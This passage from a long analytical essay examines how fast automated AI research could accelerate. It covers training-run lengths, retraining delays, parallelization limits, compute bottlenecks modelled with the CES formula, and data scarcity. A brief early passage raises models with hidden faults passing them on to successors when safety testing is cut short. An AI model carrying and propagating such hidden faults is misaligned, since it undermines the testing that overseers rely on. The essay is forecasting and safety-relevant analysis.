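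Safety testing has no standard length. Testers can run thousands of short tests at once, so automation could cut much of this work to hours. Tests of long tasks are harder to speed up, because testers have to let a model work for three days to learn whether it stays within its instructions for that long. Chan and colleagues also say that recent models have become harder to oversee, so thorough testing may need to take longer in future.

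A company could shorten a generation by using a model for research before testers finish checking it. But if the model has hidden faults, it could pass them on to its successors.

Internal deployment is already quick. People need time to learn what a new model can do, but a company with automated researchers could run the new model in place of the old one. The new researchers would still have to run experiments to find the next improvement.

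### Release dates and generation times

Some companies released models only weeks apart in 2026, but this doesn't mean that a generation already takes weeks, because a new release doesn't require a new base model, the product of the main training run. A company can release several versions of one base model, each with more post-training than the last. METR's three unreleased Anthropic models finished training within about three months of one another, but those dates don't show whether Anthropic trained a new base model for each.

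Even new base models can appear more often than the feedback loop completes a round. Suppose a company always has six 90-day training runs in progress, each on a sixth of its chips, and starts a new one every 15 days. A base model then comes out every 15 days. But a model that finishes today can only improve the design of runs that haven't started, and the first of those will finish in 90 days at the earliest, so the generation time is at least 90 days.

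### Why training runs have been getting longer

In July 2025, Epoch AI analysed 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. Their training runs had been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. So training runs, the slowest step in the loop, have been getting longer, while a generation of a few days would require them to get shorter.

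A longer training run gets more training out of the same chips, but it commits the company to the methods and hardware available when the run starts. A company that waits can start with better ones, and its shorter run may produce a better model by the same date. Epoch AI estimated that each year algorithms were becoming three times as efficient and a dollar was buying 1.35 times as much computing. At those rates, a run longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile.

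A short calculation gives the same limit. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and the company chooses how many years, T, to train it. The amount of training is proportional to T, but an earlier start means worse methods and chips, by a factor of e^(−gT), where g is the combined rate of progress. The useful total is therefore:

T × e^(−gT)

The amount of useful training done by a given date is highest when the run's length, T, is 1/g. The natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35 are about 1.10 and 0.30, so g is their sum, 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. A three-month run would get only about 67% as much useful training by the same date, and an 18-month run about 70%.

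If runs had kept getting longer at the same rate, they would have reached this limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval ran from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI forecasts only that runs will then stop getting longer, but its calculation also implies that they should get shorter if software progress speeds up. The best length is always about 1.44 times as long as efficiency takes to double, counting chips and algorithms together. If chips stayed the same and efficiency doubled every two weeks, about ten times the pace that Chan and colleagues use, the best run would last about 20 days. A three-day run would be best only if efficiency doubled every two days.

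A company in a feedback loop might choose even shorter runs, because it would gain from having each model sooner. The formula leaves out this benefit because it assumes a fixed finishing date.

### Giving up ability for speed

On fixed hardware, cutting a 90-day run to 3 days without making the model worse takes a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, or about 4.9 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the company would have to use about 22 months of software progress to speed up training instead of making the model more capable. The table shows how much progress other cuts would take.

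| New length of a 90-day run | Efficiency gain needed | Doublings | Time at today's pace | Time at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 2 times | 1 | 4.5 months | 14 days |
| 30 days | 3 times | 1.6 | 7 months | 22 days |
| 10 days | 9 times | 3.2 | 14 months | 43 days |
| 3 days | 30 times | 4.9 | 22 months | 67 days |
| 1 day | 90 times | 6.5 | 29 months | 89 days |

The company accepts this loss once and can use later gains to make its models more capable. Even so, a model gets less training in a short run than in a long one, and whether a short run is worthwhile depends on how quickly methods improve.

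A 3-day training run that ends on the same day as a 90-day run can start 87 days later and use methods that are 87 days newer. At today's pace of progress, those methods are about 1.6 times as efficient, so the 3-day run, with a thirtieth of the compute, gets about 5% as much effective training. At ten times today's pace, they are about 80 times as efficient, and the 3-day run gets about 2.7 times as much effective training as the 90-day run. A 20-day run ending on the same day would get nearly eight times as much as the 90-day run.

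A 3-day run would overtake a 90-day one once efficiency doubled in less than about 18 days, or nearly eight times as fast as it does now. Training runs of a few days therefore become attractive only after software progress has become several times faster, when three-month runs would be slowing the company down.

### Davidson's study of retraining

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, examines how much waiting for new training runs would delay an intelligence explosion. Davidson starts from his estimate that, after full automation, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. He thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

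This estimate assumes that every improvement is useful immediately. If the company has to train a new model each time, doubling the overall pace means halving both research time and training time. Halving training time takes one more doubling of efficiency, so the pace of progress doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios by the largest proportion, because a company that would otherwise have needed only one doubling now needs two.

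In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency. By the same reasoning, retraining would raise this to 3.6, and progress would become ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17. This delay is much shorter than in Li and colleagues' model, where a three-month lag put off the tenfold pace until roughly year four. Li and colleagues kept the lag fixed, whereas Davidson lets training runs get shorter as progress speeds up.

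Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models that start when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the system continuously. The table shows how long each version takes to reach infinite capability, which Davidson uses as a convenient end point, not a prediction.

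| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | Not reported | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining made the explosion take about three times as long when the initial training run lasted 100 days and about twice as long when it lasted 30. It didn't prevent the explosion in any case. Davidson concluded that an explosion would probably take more than ten months if training runs still lasted about three months when it began, unless improvements that don't need retraining were large.

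These delays are much longer than 20% because the simpler argument assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along, whereas in the spreadsheet full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. So how much retraining matters depends partly on how gradually AI takes over the research.

The spreadsheet probably understates the delay because it adds new training to what the system has already learned, while a new neural network design might have to be trained from scratch. The note's text also has effective training rising 100-fold in 200 days, but the accompanying table has it rising only 13-fold.

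More importantly, neither calculation sets a minimum length for a training run, so retraining could not have prevented the explosion in either one. Davidson's argument convincingly answers the claim that three-month runs would prevent any acceleration. But it can't show how short the runs could become, and he acknowledges that retraining would cause a much longer delay if companies couldn't spread the training over enough chips at once.

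### Improving a model without starting again

Post-training can improve a model without repeating the main training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and having it check several answers before choosing one. They used published test results to estimate how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. The estimate was more than a fivefold increase for most techniques and more than 20-fold for some.

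The additional training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original run. For a 90-day run, 1% is about 22 hours on the same chips. A fivefold gain equals about 2.3 doublings, or more than ten months of software progress at the current rate. By this measure, less than a day of computing could sometimes produce as much progress as most of a year's research, though finding the technique would take extra time.

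That comparison makes post-training look more powerful than it is, because many of the gains were limited to particular tasks. Training a model on examples of people following instructions raised its scores on instruction-following tests by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but did not improve its scores on many other language tests.

Some techniques also made models need much more compute to run. In one case, choosing the best of 100 candidate answers to mathematics problems improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. A company that used this technique for all its AI researchers could run only about 1/200 as many on the same chips.

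Much of AI's progress in mathematics and programming since the 2023 review has come from models learning from their own attempts, so the 1% figure may be too low for current models. Chan and colleagues think repeated post-training might avoid the need for long training runs, but they don't know how far it can go.

Some newer evidence suggests that AI systems can make improvements of this kind themselves. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a system in which teams of AI agents improve scaffolds and kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. On Terminal Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, the system's scaffolds completed 2.2 percentage points more of the tasks than those from a rival automated method. Its kernels achieved average speed-ups 32% to 37% higher than the rival's. A company could use better kernels without training a new model, and they could also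 shorten the next training run.

These are modest gains over another automated method, and they don't show that a fixed model could keep improving itself indefinitely. More plausibly, each base model would go through a series of quick improvements, with smaller and smaller gains until the next base model is ready. Parts of the loop would then take hours or days, while the longest part would still take weeks or months.

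### Work that has to happen in order

More chips or researchers can shorten a job only if they can divide it among themselves. A training run updates the model's numbers many times, and each update starts from the result of the one before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run needs a million updates. Each update can take nearly eight seconds if the run is to finish in 90 days, but only about a quarter of a second if it is to finish in 3. If calculating and exchanging the results takes half a second per update no matter how many chips are used, the run will take almost six days. Only faster hardware or a method that needs fewer updates would shorten it further.

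Research as a whole has similar limits. Phil Trammell's July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, examines them, and *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) summarises the argument. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine the results.

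Trammell imagines a factory whose engineers want to double the rate at which it builds robots. They have to think of changes, make them, test them and usually repeat the process several times. With an accurate simulator, they could test many changes at once and finish sooner. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, the speed of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work together.

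AI research can't avoid this problem by trying every possible model at once, because there are too many. Even if each of a model's ten trillion numbers could take only two values, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the equipment needed to store all the possible models.

Trammell describes three possible outcomes after full automation. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens but is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

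Suppose that in Chan and colleagues' example, the limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work together has already been reached and rises by only 80% with each doubling of efficiency. Jones's formula then gives a rough estimate of three years for the pace of progress to increase tenfold, instead of 17 months. By the same formula, progress would be exponential if the limit rose by about 65% each time, and would slow down if it rose by less. That threshold depends on the same uncertain values of λ and β as before.

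*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a fast-growing AI workforce would do the easily divided tasks first, leaving those that are harder to share. In Jones's formula, λ would then fall as the workforce grew. In Chan and colleagues' example, acceleration would stop if λ fell from 1.40 to 1.01.

Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, because new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment records. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of each extra copy. He expects future training methods to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

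*AReaL-RSI* provides some evidence that better coordination makes a group of AI researchers more productive. When its agents shared results and had specialised roles, the kernels they produced took 2% to 28% less time to run than those from agents working independently. Giving the agents roles also helped more than sharing results alone in all seven reported comparisons. Trammell's argument depends instead on how quickly the largest useful group can grow.

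More capable researchers could also shorten work that can't be sped up by adding researchers. If an AI system chose its experiments so well that it needed two rounds instead of six to find an improvement, that part of the generation would take a third as long on the same hardware. Trammell counts greater intelligence as a separate way for AI to speed up research, one not bound by the limits on parallel work. It could greatly reduce the number of experiments that have to run one after another, though it wouldn't remove the waiting time within each one.

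Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which would dominate. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see how many agents can work together before extra ones start repeating others' work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools. Keeping the time fixed would help them separate the limits of teamwork from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

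## Would a fixed supply of computing power stop the acceleration?

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, millions of AI researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people now use for experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this constraint the best objection to such an explosion, although he doesn't ultimately find it convincing.

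Progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down once AI researchers had made their experiments as efficient as they could. This is because ideas get harder to find, so each advance tends to need more experiments than the last.

The supply of computing power is growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But that is only about 10% a month, so if the loop ran in weeks or months, new chips would arrive too slowly to help much.

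### Who gets the chips

Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the actual computing than of the spending.

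A company short of compute for experiments can't free up much by cutting its final training runs. If OpenAI had cancelled all of them in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for everything else.

Running AI researchers also takes chips away from their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. It may still be small, but it can't grow 100-fold many more times.

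### The CES formula

Economists often describe bottlenecks with a formula called the CES production function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Applied to AI research, it is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here, Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, human and artificial. All three start at 1. The weight α (alpha) sets how much compute matters compared with labour at the start, and Davidson assumes they matter equally, so α is 0.5. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution:

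σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When ρ is 0, σ is 1. With equal weights and a fixed supply of compute, the pace of progress is then proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast, and adding more would keep increasing the pace without limit.

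When ρ is negative, a fixed supply of compute limits how fast progress can go, even with an unlimited number of researchers. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. If K stays at 1, only the compute term remains, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). This limit is 2^5, or 32, when ρ is −0.2, and 2^2, or 4, when ρ is −0.5.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
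|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson says that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI had argued that a software-driven explosion would soon end, using a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. That value puts the ceiling at only 5 or 6.

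The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guessed from research budgets, the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8. If its weight is one-third, the ceiling rises to 243.

### A burst before the slowdown

Acceleration would stop well before the pace reached its ceiling. When compute is fixed, each 1% of extra labour adds less than 1% to the pace. If labour and compute have equal weights, it adds 0.5% at first, so progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 2 rather than 1. If ρ is −0.2 and labour has already grown 1,000-fold, another 1% adds only 0.2%, and r has to be above about 5.

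Whitfill and Wu derive that if σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating in the long run only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. They consider that condition fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

But progress could still be very fast for a while, as with an r below 1. Suppose full automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 1,000, and labour then grows in step with algorithmic efficiency. The next table uses Jones's formula with λ at 1 and β at 0.72, which gives an r of about 1.39. At today's pace, each doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, or 137 days.

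| Doubling of efficiency | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 days | 16 days | 47 days |
| 2nd | 5 days | 23 days | 76 days |
| 3rd | 6 days | 34 days | 124 days |
| 4th | 7 days | 51 days | 202 days |
| 5th | 9 days | 77 days | 331 days |
| 6th | 10 days | 117 days | 543 days |

Progress slows in every column, so the acceleration doesn't sustain itself in any of these cases. But with a ρ of −0.2, the first three doublings take about ten weeks, compared with more than 13 months at today's pace. With a ρ of −0.5, they take eight months, and the fourth doubling takes longer than it would at today's pace.

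These figures are illustrative. They leave out the time needed to train new models and are based on the assumption that better algorithms don't reduce the computing power each experiment needs. The size of any real burst would depend on σ and on how suddenly AI takes over the research.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. In most of the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion could change the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over a range nearly that wide.

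The studies also tend to cover short periods. Over longer ones, economists find weaker bottlenecks, and a σ of 1 describes long-run growth quite well. To explain the difference, Davidson borrows Charles Jones's suggestion that businesses can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers until they find new ways of working. A factory might need years to do that, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

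In the most extreme case, a vast number of AI researchers could replace an experiment by doing all of the neural network's calculations in their heads. Davidson offers this only to show that labour can replace compute in principle. It doesn't help much in practice, because AI researchers run on chips too, and doing the arithmetic this way would use far more compute than running the experiment.

Davidson's point about quality is stronger. Economists' estimates describe what happens when a business hires more workers, but AI researchers could also become more intelligent and think faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but better researchers do choose better experiments, which saves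 compute.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. With unlimited superintelligent researchers, a company could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, improve every program it uses and come up with much better ideas. He thinks these changes would surely speed up progress more than tenfold, which would rule out any ρ below about −0.3. He admits that a sceptic could disagree, and he has no measurement to prove the sceptic wrong.

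He thinks the most important reply is that AI can improve in several ways, and it's enough for one of them to avoid the bottleneck. Better scaffolds, for example, may need few large experiments. This is a good reason to expect some progress without more compute, but it's less clear that any of these methods could keep producing large gains after researchers had found the easy ones.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software-driven explosion that raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He says the exact value of ρ within his range would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. But when labour has grown only 1,000-fold, the formula already gives a pace three times as high for a ρ of 0 as for −0.2, so the uncertainty would matter earlier than he suggests.

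### Bottlenecks since 2012

A low σ is also hard to reconcile with the history of AI. The current wave of progress began in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images. By one rough estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since then, while research labour has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

Suppose labour and compute mattered equally in 2012 and ρ is −0.4, close to the manufacturing estimate. Compute has since grown about 30,000 times as much as labour, so 1% more compute would now speed up progress by less than 0.02%. A company minimising its costs would spend about 2% of its research budget on compute, but AI companies spend a large part of their budgets on it and keep buying more.

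If labour and compute instead matter equally today, the same formula implies, also implausibly, that extra researchers would have been almost useless in 2012, when compute was much scarcer.

A thought experiment raises a similar difficulty. If a company had all of OpenAI's chips, but its researchers thought ten times as slowly and the best of them was only as good as OpenAI's median researcher, it would surely make much slower progress. So it would be a strange coincidence if researchers faster and better than OpenAI's made almost no difference, because extra ability would have to stop being useful at exactly the level people have reached. A defender of the bottleneck argument can reply that researchers at AI companies already ask for more compute, while the slow researchers would struggle to use what they had.

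Davidson accepted that the historical argument counts heavily against the simple formula. But the argument is much weaker if the scarce input is large experiments, not compute in general. Companies have used much of their extra compute to train larger models, so the number of experiments they can run at, say, a hundredth the size of their largest model may have changed little since 2012. In that case, the formula would not predict that labour had become the only bottleneck.

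In his note, Davidson argued that the world can now run far fewer of these near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. Software progress hasn't slowed, so he doubts that such experiments are essential. This is reasonable evidence, but a company whose research budget grew as fast as its training runs could have kept running as many large experiments, even while the world total fell.

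### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the company's number of staff, their wages, its compute and the price of renting chips.

Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. Computing became much cheaper over the period compared with wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought a great deal more of it per researcher, and if it can't, they should have bought only a little more. In symbols:

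ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

Here, K/L is research compute per member of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. This baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that companies used about six times as much compute per person when its price halved relative to wages. There is no ceiling on the pace when σ is that high. If compute and labour have equal weights, 1,000 times as much labour would raise the pace about 330-fold.

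In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest AI models. They measure it by dividing research compute by training compute, so a company whose AI models become ten times as large needs ten times as much research compute to run the same number of experiments. This gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

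An invented example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages and staff numbers stay the same, and the company buys six times as much research compute. By the first measure, compute looks like an excellent substitute for labour, because the company bought much more of it when the price fell. But suppose its training runs have also become six times as large. Each frontier-scale experiment now uses six times as much compute at half the price, so it costs three times as much, and the company still runs as many as before. By the second measure, compute and labour look like perfect complements, because the company paid triple for its experiments without replacing any of them with extra researchers.

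Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. The baseline has better data behind it. But if it were the right model, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show whether companies run more or fewer of them when their estimated price changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

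The one-third ratio is also very different from Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs made up only a tenth of OpenAI's research spending. The two figures may use different definitions of training. Epoch AI notes that reports of OpenAI's 2024 spending listed $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", but did not make the difference between these categories entirely clear. A wrong ratio would not affect either estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, but the true ratio could have changed a lot over ten years.

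Both results hold up fairly well when Whitfill and Wu vary the data, except that the baseline σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. The paper describes this as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, which means a fixed supply of compute would eventually limit the pace of research. In practice the bottleneck would be weak, since with equal weights the ceiling would be about 325 times the current pace.

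The second model gives values of σ between −0.77 and 0.13. Even at 0.13, unlimited labour would speed up progress by only about 10%, far less than the studies of manufacturing suggest. With 27 observations and such rough measurements, neither model is good evidence for a particular value of σ.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

Compute could also limit progress even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. If companies could not make their training runs any larger, they might gain little from the next such algorithm.

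Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence for this from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the efficiency of the main stage of training had improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold for small models and nearly 100-fold for frontier models. So part of what looks like software progress may have depended on the growth of compute.

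The usual formula for AI capability, C, leaves this out, because it simply multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by training compute, T. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. While A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability as in the usual formula. Once A reaches T, further improvements to algorithms have no effect until training compute grows. The table shows what happens when training compute starts at 100.

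| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Usual formula, compute stays at 100 | Alternative, compute stays at 100 | Alternative, compute grows with A after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

With compute fixed, capability stops rising at 10,000, no matter how much the algorithms improve. Better algorithms would no longer produce better AI researchers, so that part of the feedback loop would stop even if r were very high. Discoveries that let existing models run on less compute could still increase the number of AI researchers.

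The two formulas give identical results until efficiency reaches 100. Someone who looked only at the largest models while compute was growing fast enough could not tell which formula was right.

The extreme version is too pessimistic, because it implies that small training runs stop benefiting from new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress at small scale, but efficiency there still grew 1.5-fold a year, which doubles it in about 20 months. The correct formula is probably somewhere between the two.

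Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies' priorities may explain the pattern. Companies have increased their compute every year, so they have looked for algorithms that work well in ever larger training runs. They have had little reason to improve small runs, though academic researchers do some of this work. If compute stopped growing, or if a company told its AI researchers to find improvements using a fixed stock of chips, research might shift to algorithms that suit the available compute.

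This reply is plausible, but it means past rates of progress are a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware. It also affects Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make research at least 15% more productive to sustain acceleration. They assumed that better algorithms raise a model's score as much as an equal increase in training compute. If algorithms help less than that when compute is fixed, the threshold is above 15%.

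### Learning from small experiments

AI researchers would need few frontier-scale experiments if they could predict the results from much smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu represent this in their second model with a number x, which multiplies the number of experiments a company can run. If researchers can learn as much from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute, x is 1,000, and the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments.

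A constant x would not change whether an explosion happens, because it raises the number of experiments only once. But x might keep growing if better AI researchers could learn from smaller and smaller experiments. If x doubled every time research labour doubled, both inputs would grow together and the bottleneck would disappear, even with a σ of zero. If x grew more slowly than labour, the bottleneck would still occur, but later.

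Davidson also argues that when algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips, so it can run twice as many experiments at that level. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this isn't a gain, because the company's largest models improve too, and experiments at the frontier need as much compute as before. The disagreement is about whether researchers can keep learning from models that fall further behind the frontier.

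Some gains appear only at large scale, so small experiments can miss them. Suppose a new method is 10% worse than the old one in a tiny training run, equally good in a run ten times as large, and 10% better in a run a hundred times as large. A researcher who tried only the smallest size would reject it, but one who tried all three could see the trend and predict a larger gain at the frontier. That prediction might still be wrong, and checking it would eventually require a large run. Better AI researchers could waste fewer large runs on methods that fail, but nobody knows how many fewer.

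### An experiment to measure the bottleneck

A company could measure the bottleneck directly by randomly varying how much labour and experiment compute its research teams get. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes random compute budgets and studies at different scales, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well. They note that this would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI agents. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

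The survey would probably not settle the question, because no manager could guess accurately enough to distinguish between the values of ρ. With equal weights and compute fixed, the CES formula predicts that doubling labour raises the pace of research by 41% if ρ is 0, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 37% if it is −0.5. With 1,000 times as much labour, the predicted increases are 32-fold, 10-fold and less than 4-fold, differences large enough to detect with even a rough experiment.

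AI agents make such a large range possible. A company could run Trammell's proposed test with groups of one, 30 and 1,000 agents, and give some groups ten or a hundred times as much compute for experiments as others, not counting the compute that runs the agents. If the largest groups did little better than the smaller ones with the same compute for experiments, but much better with more, compute would be the bottleneck. If they did little better even with plenty of compute, the cause would more likely be poor coordination or a lack of good ideas.

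The company would then have to test each group's best methods in a series of larger training runs. If the small-budget groups' methods worked as well at large scale as the large-budget groups' methods, AI researchers would need few frontier-scale experiments. If the small-budget groups' methods lost their advantage as the runs got larger, Whitfill and Wu's second model would be closer to the truth, and adding AI researchers would not make up for a shortage of chips.

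## Would scarce data or hard-to-automate tasks stop it?

Training data could run short as well as chips. AI companies trained their language models largely on text that people had put on the internet, and no company controls how fast that supply grows. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 forecast by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues to argue that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. An intelligence explosion would make the shortage much worse, because if AI compressed ten years of research into one, the internet would have had only one year to grow.

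Companies can pay experts to write new examples, but this is slow and expensive. Chan and colleagues add that people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI system that is better than they are.

Better algorithms could help by getting more out of the same text. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2024 study of language models that argued most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, so data would not become a bottleneck. But some apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in data.

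### Better algorithms or better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data accounts for a large part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. Researchers usually attribute to algorithms whatever improvement they can't explain by extra compute, so their estimates include the effect of better data.

His best example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. He says their designs and training methods are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better on tests. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages with little filtering, while Qwen3 also learned from vast numbers of artificial questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, similar to those in the tests. Llama 2 probably knows more about subjects the tests don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

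Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence and is relying on his experience in the field. He proposes an experiment that could settle the question. Researchers would train a 2022 model design and a 2025 design on data from each of those years, using the same amount of compute every time. If the old design did nearly as well as the new one on the 2025 data, most of the progress would have come from data. He would bet heavily on that result.

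Anson Ho weighs this claim in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, that would be a million-fold gain, which seems far more than the differences between their algorithms could explain. Better data could explain part of it. For example, researchers trained a small model, DistilBERT, to imitate a larger one, and it kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute.

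However, Ho notes that some studies tried to leave out models trained in this way and still found very fast progress. The other likely explanation is that a few algorithms work much better in large training runs. He thinks both explanations are partly right, but that data better explains the year before he wrote, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

Imitation is also less useful for an intelligence explosion than you might expect from the DistilBERT figures, because it needs a better model to copy. It can help a company make its best model cheaper to run or catch up with a rival, but there is no better model for the best one to copy.

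If Millidge is right, estimates of r that attribute all software progress to researchers are too high for a world where the supply of good data stops growing, as they are for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Millidge became slightly less inclined to expect human-level AI soon. He argues that if companies need experts to demonstrate every skill, their models still lack some essential ability to learn, and that covering every skill this way would take a very long time.

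How much a shortage of data matters depends on whether people or AI systems make the data. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of web text gives a one-time gain, but that companies may be able to keep producing more data for post-training and automate much of the work. For instance, AI systems could help design new training tasks.

### Fast feedback in AI research, slow feedback in biology

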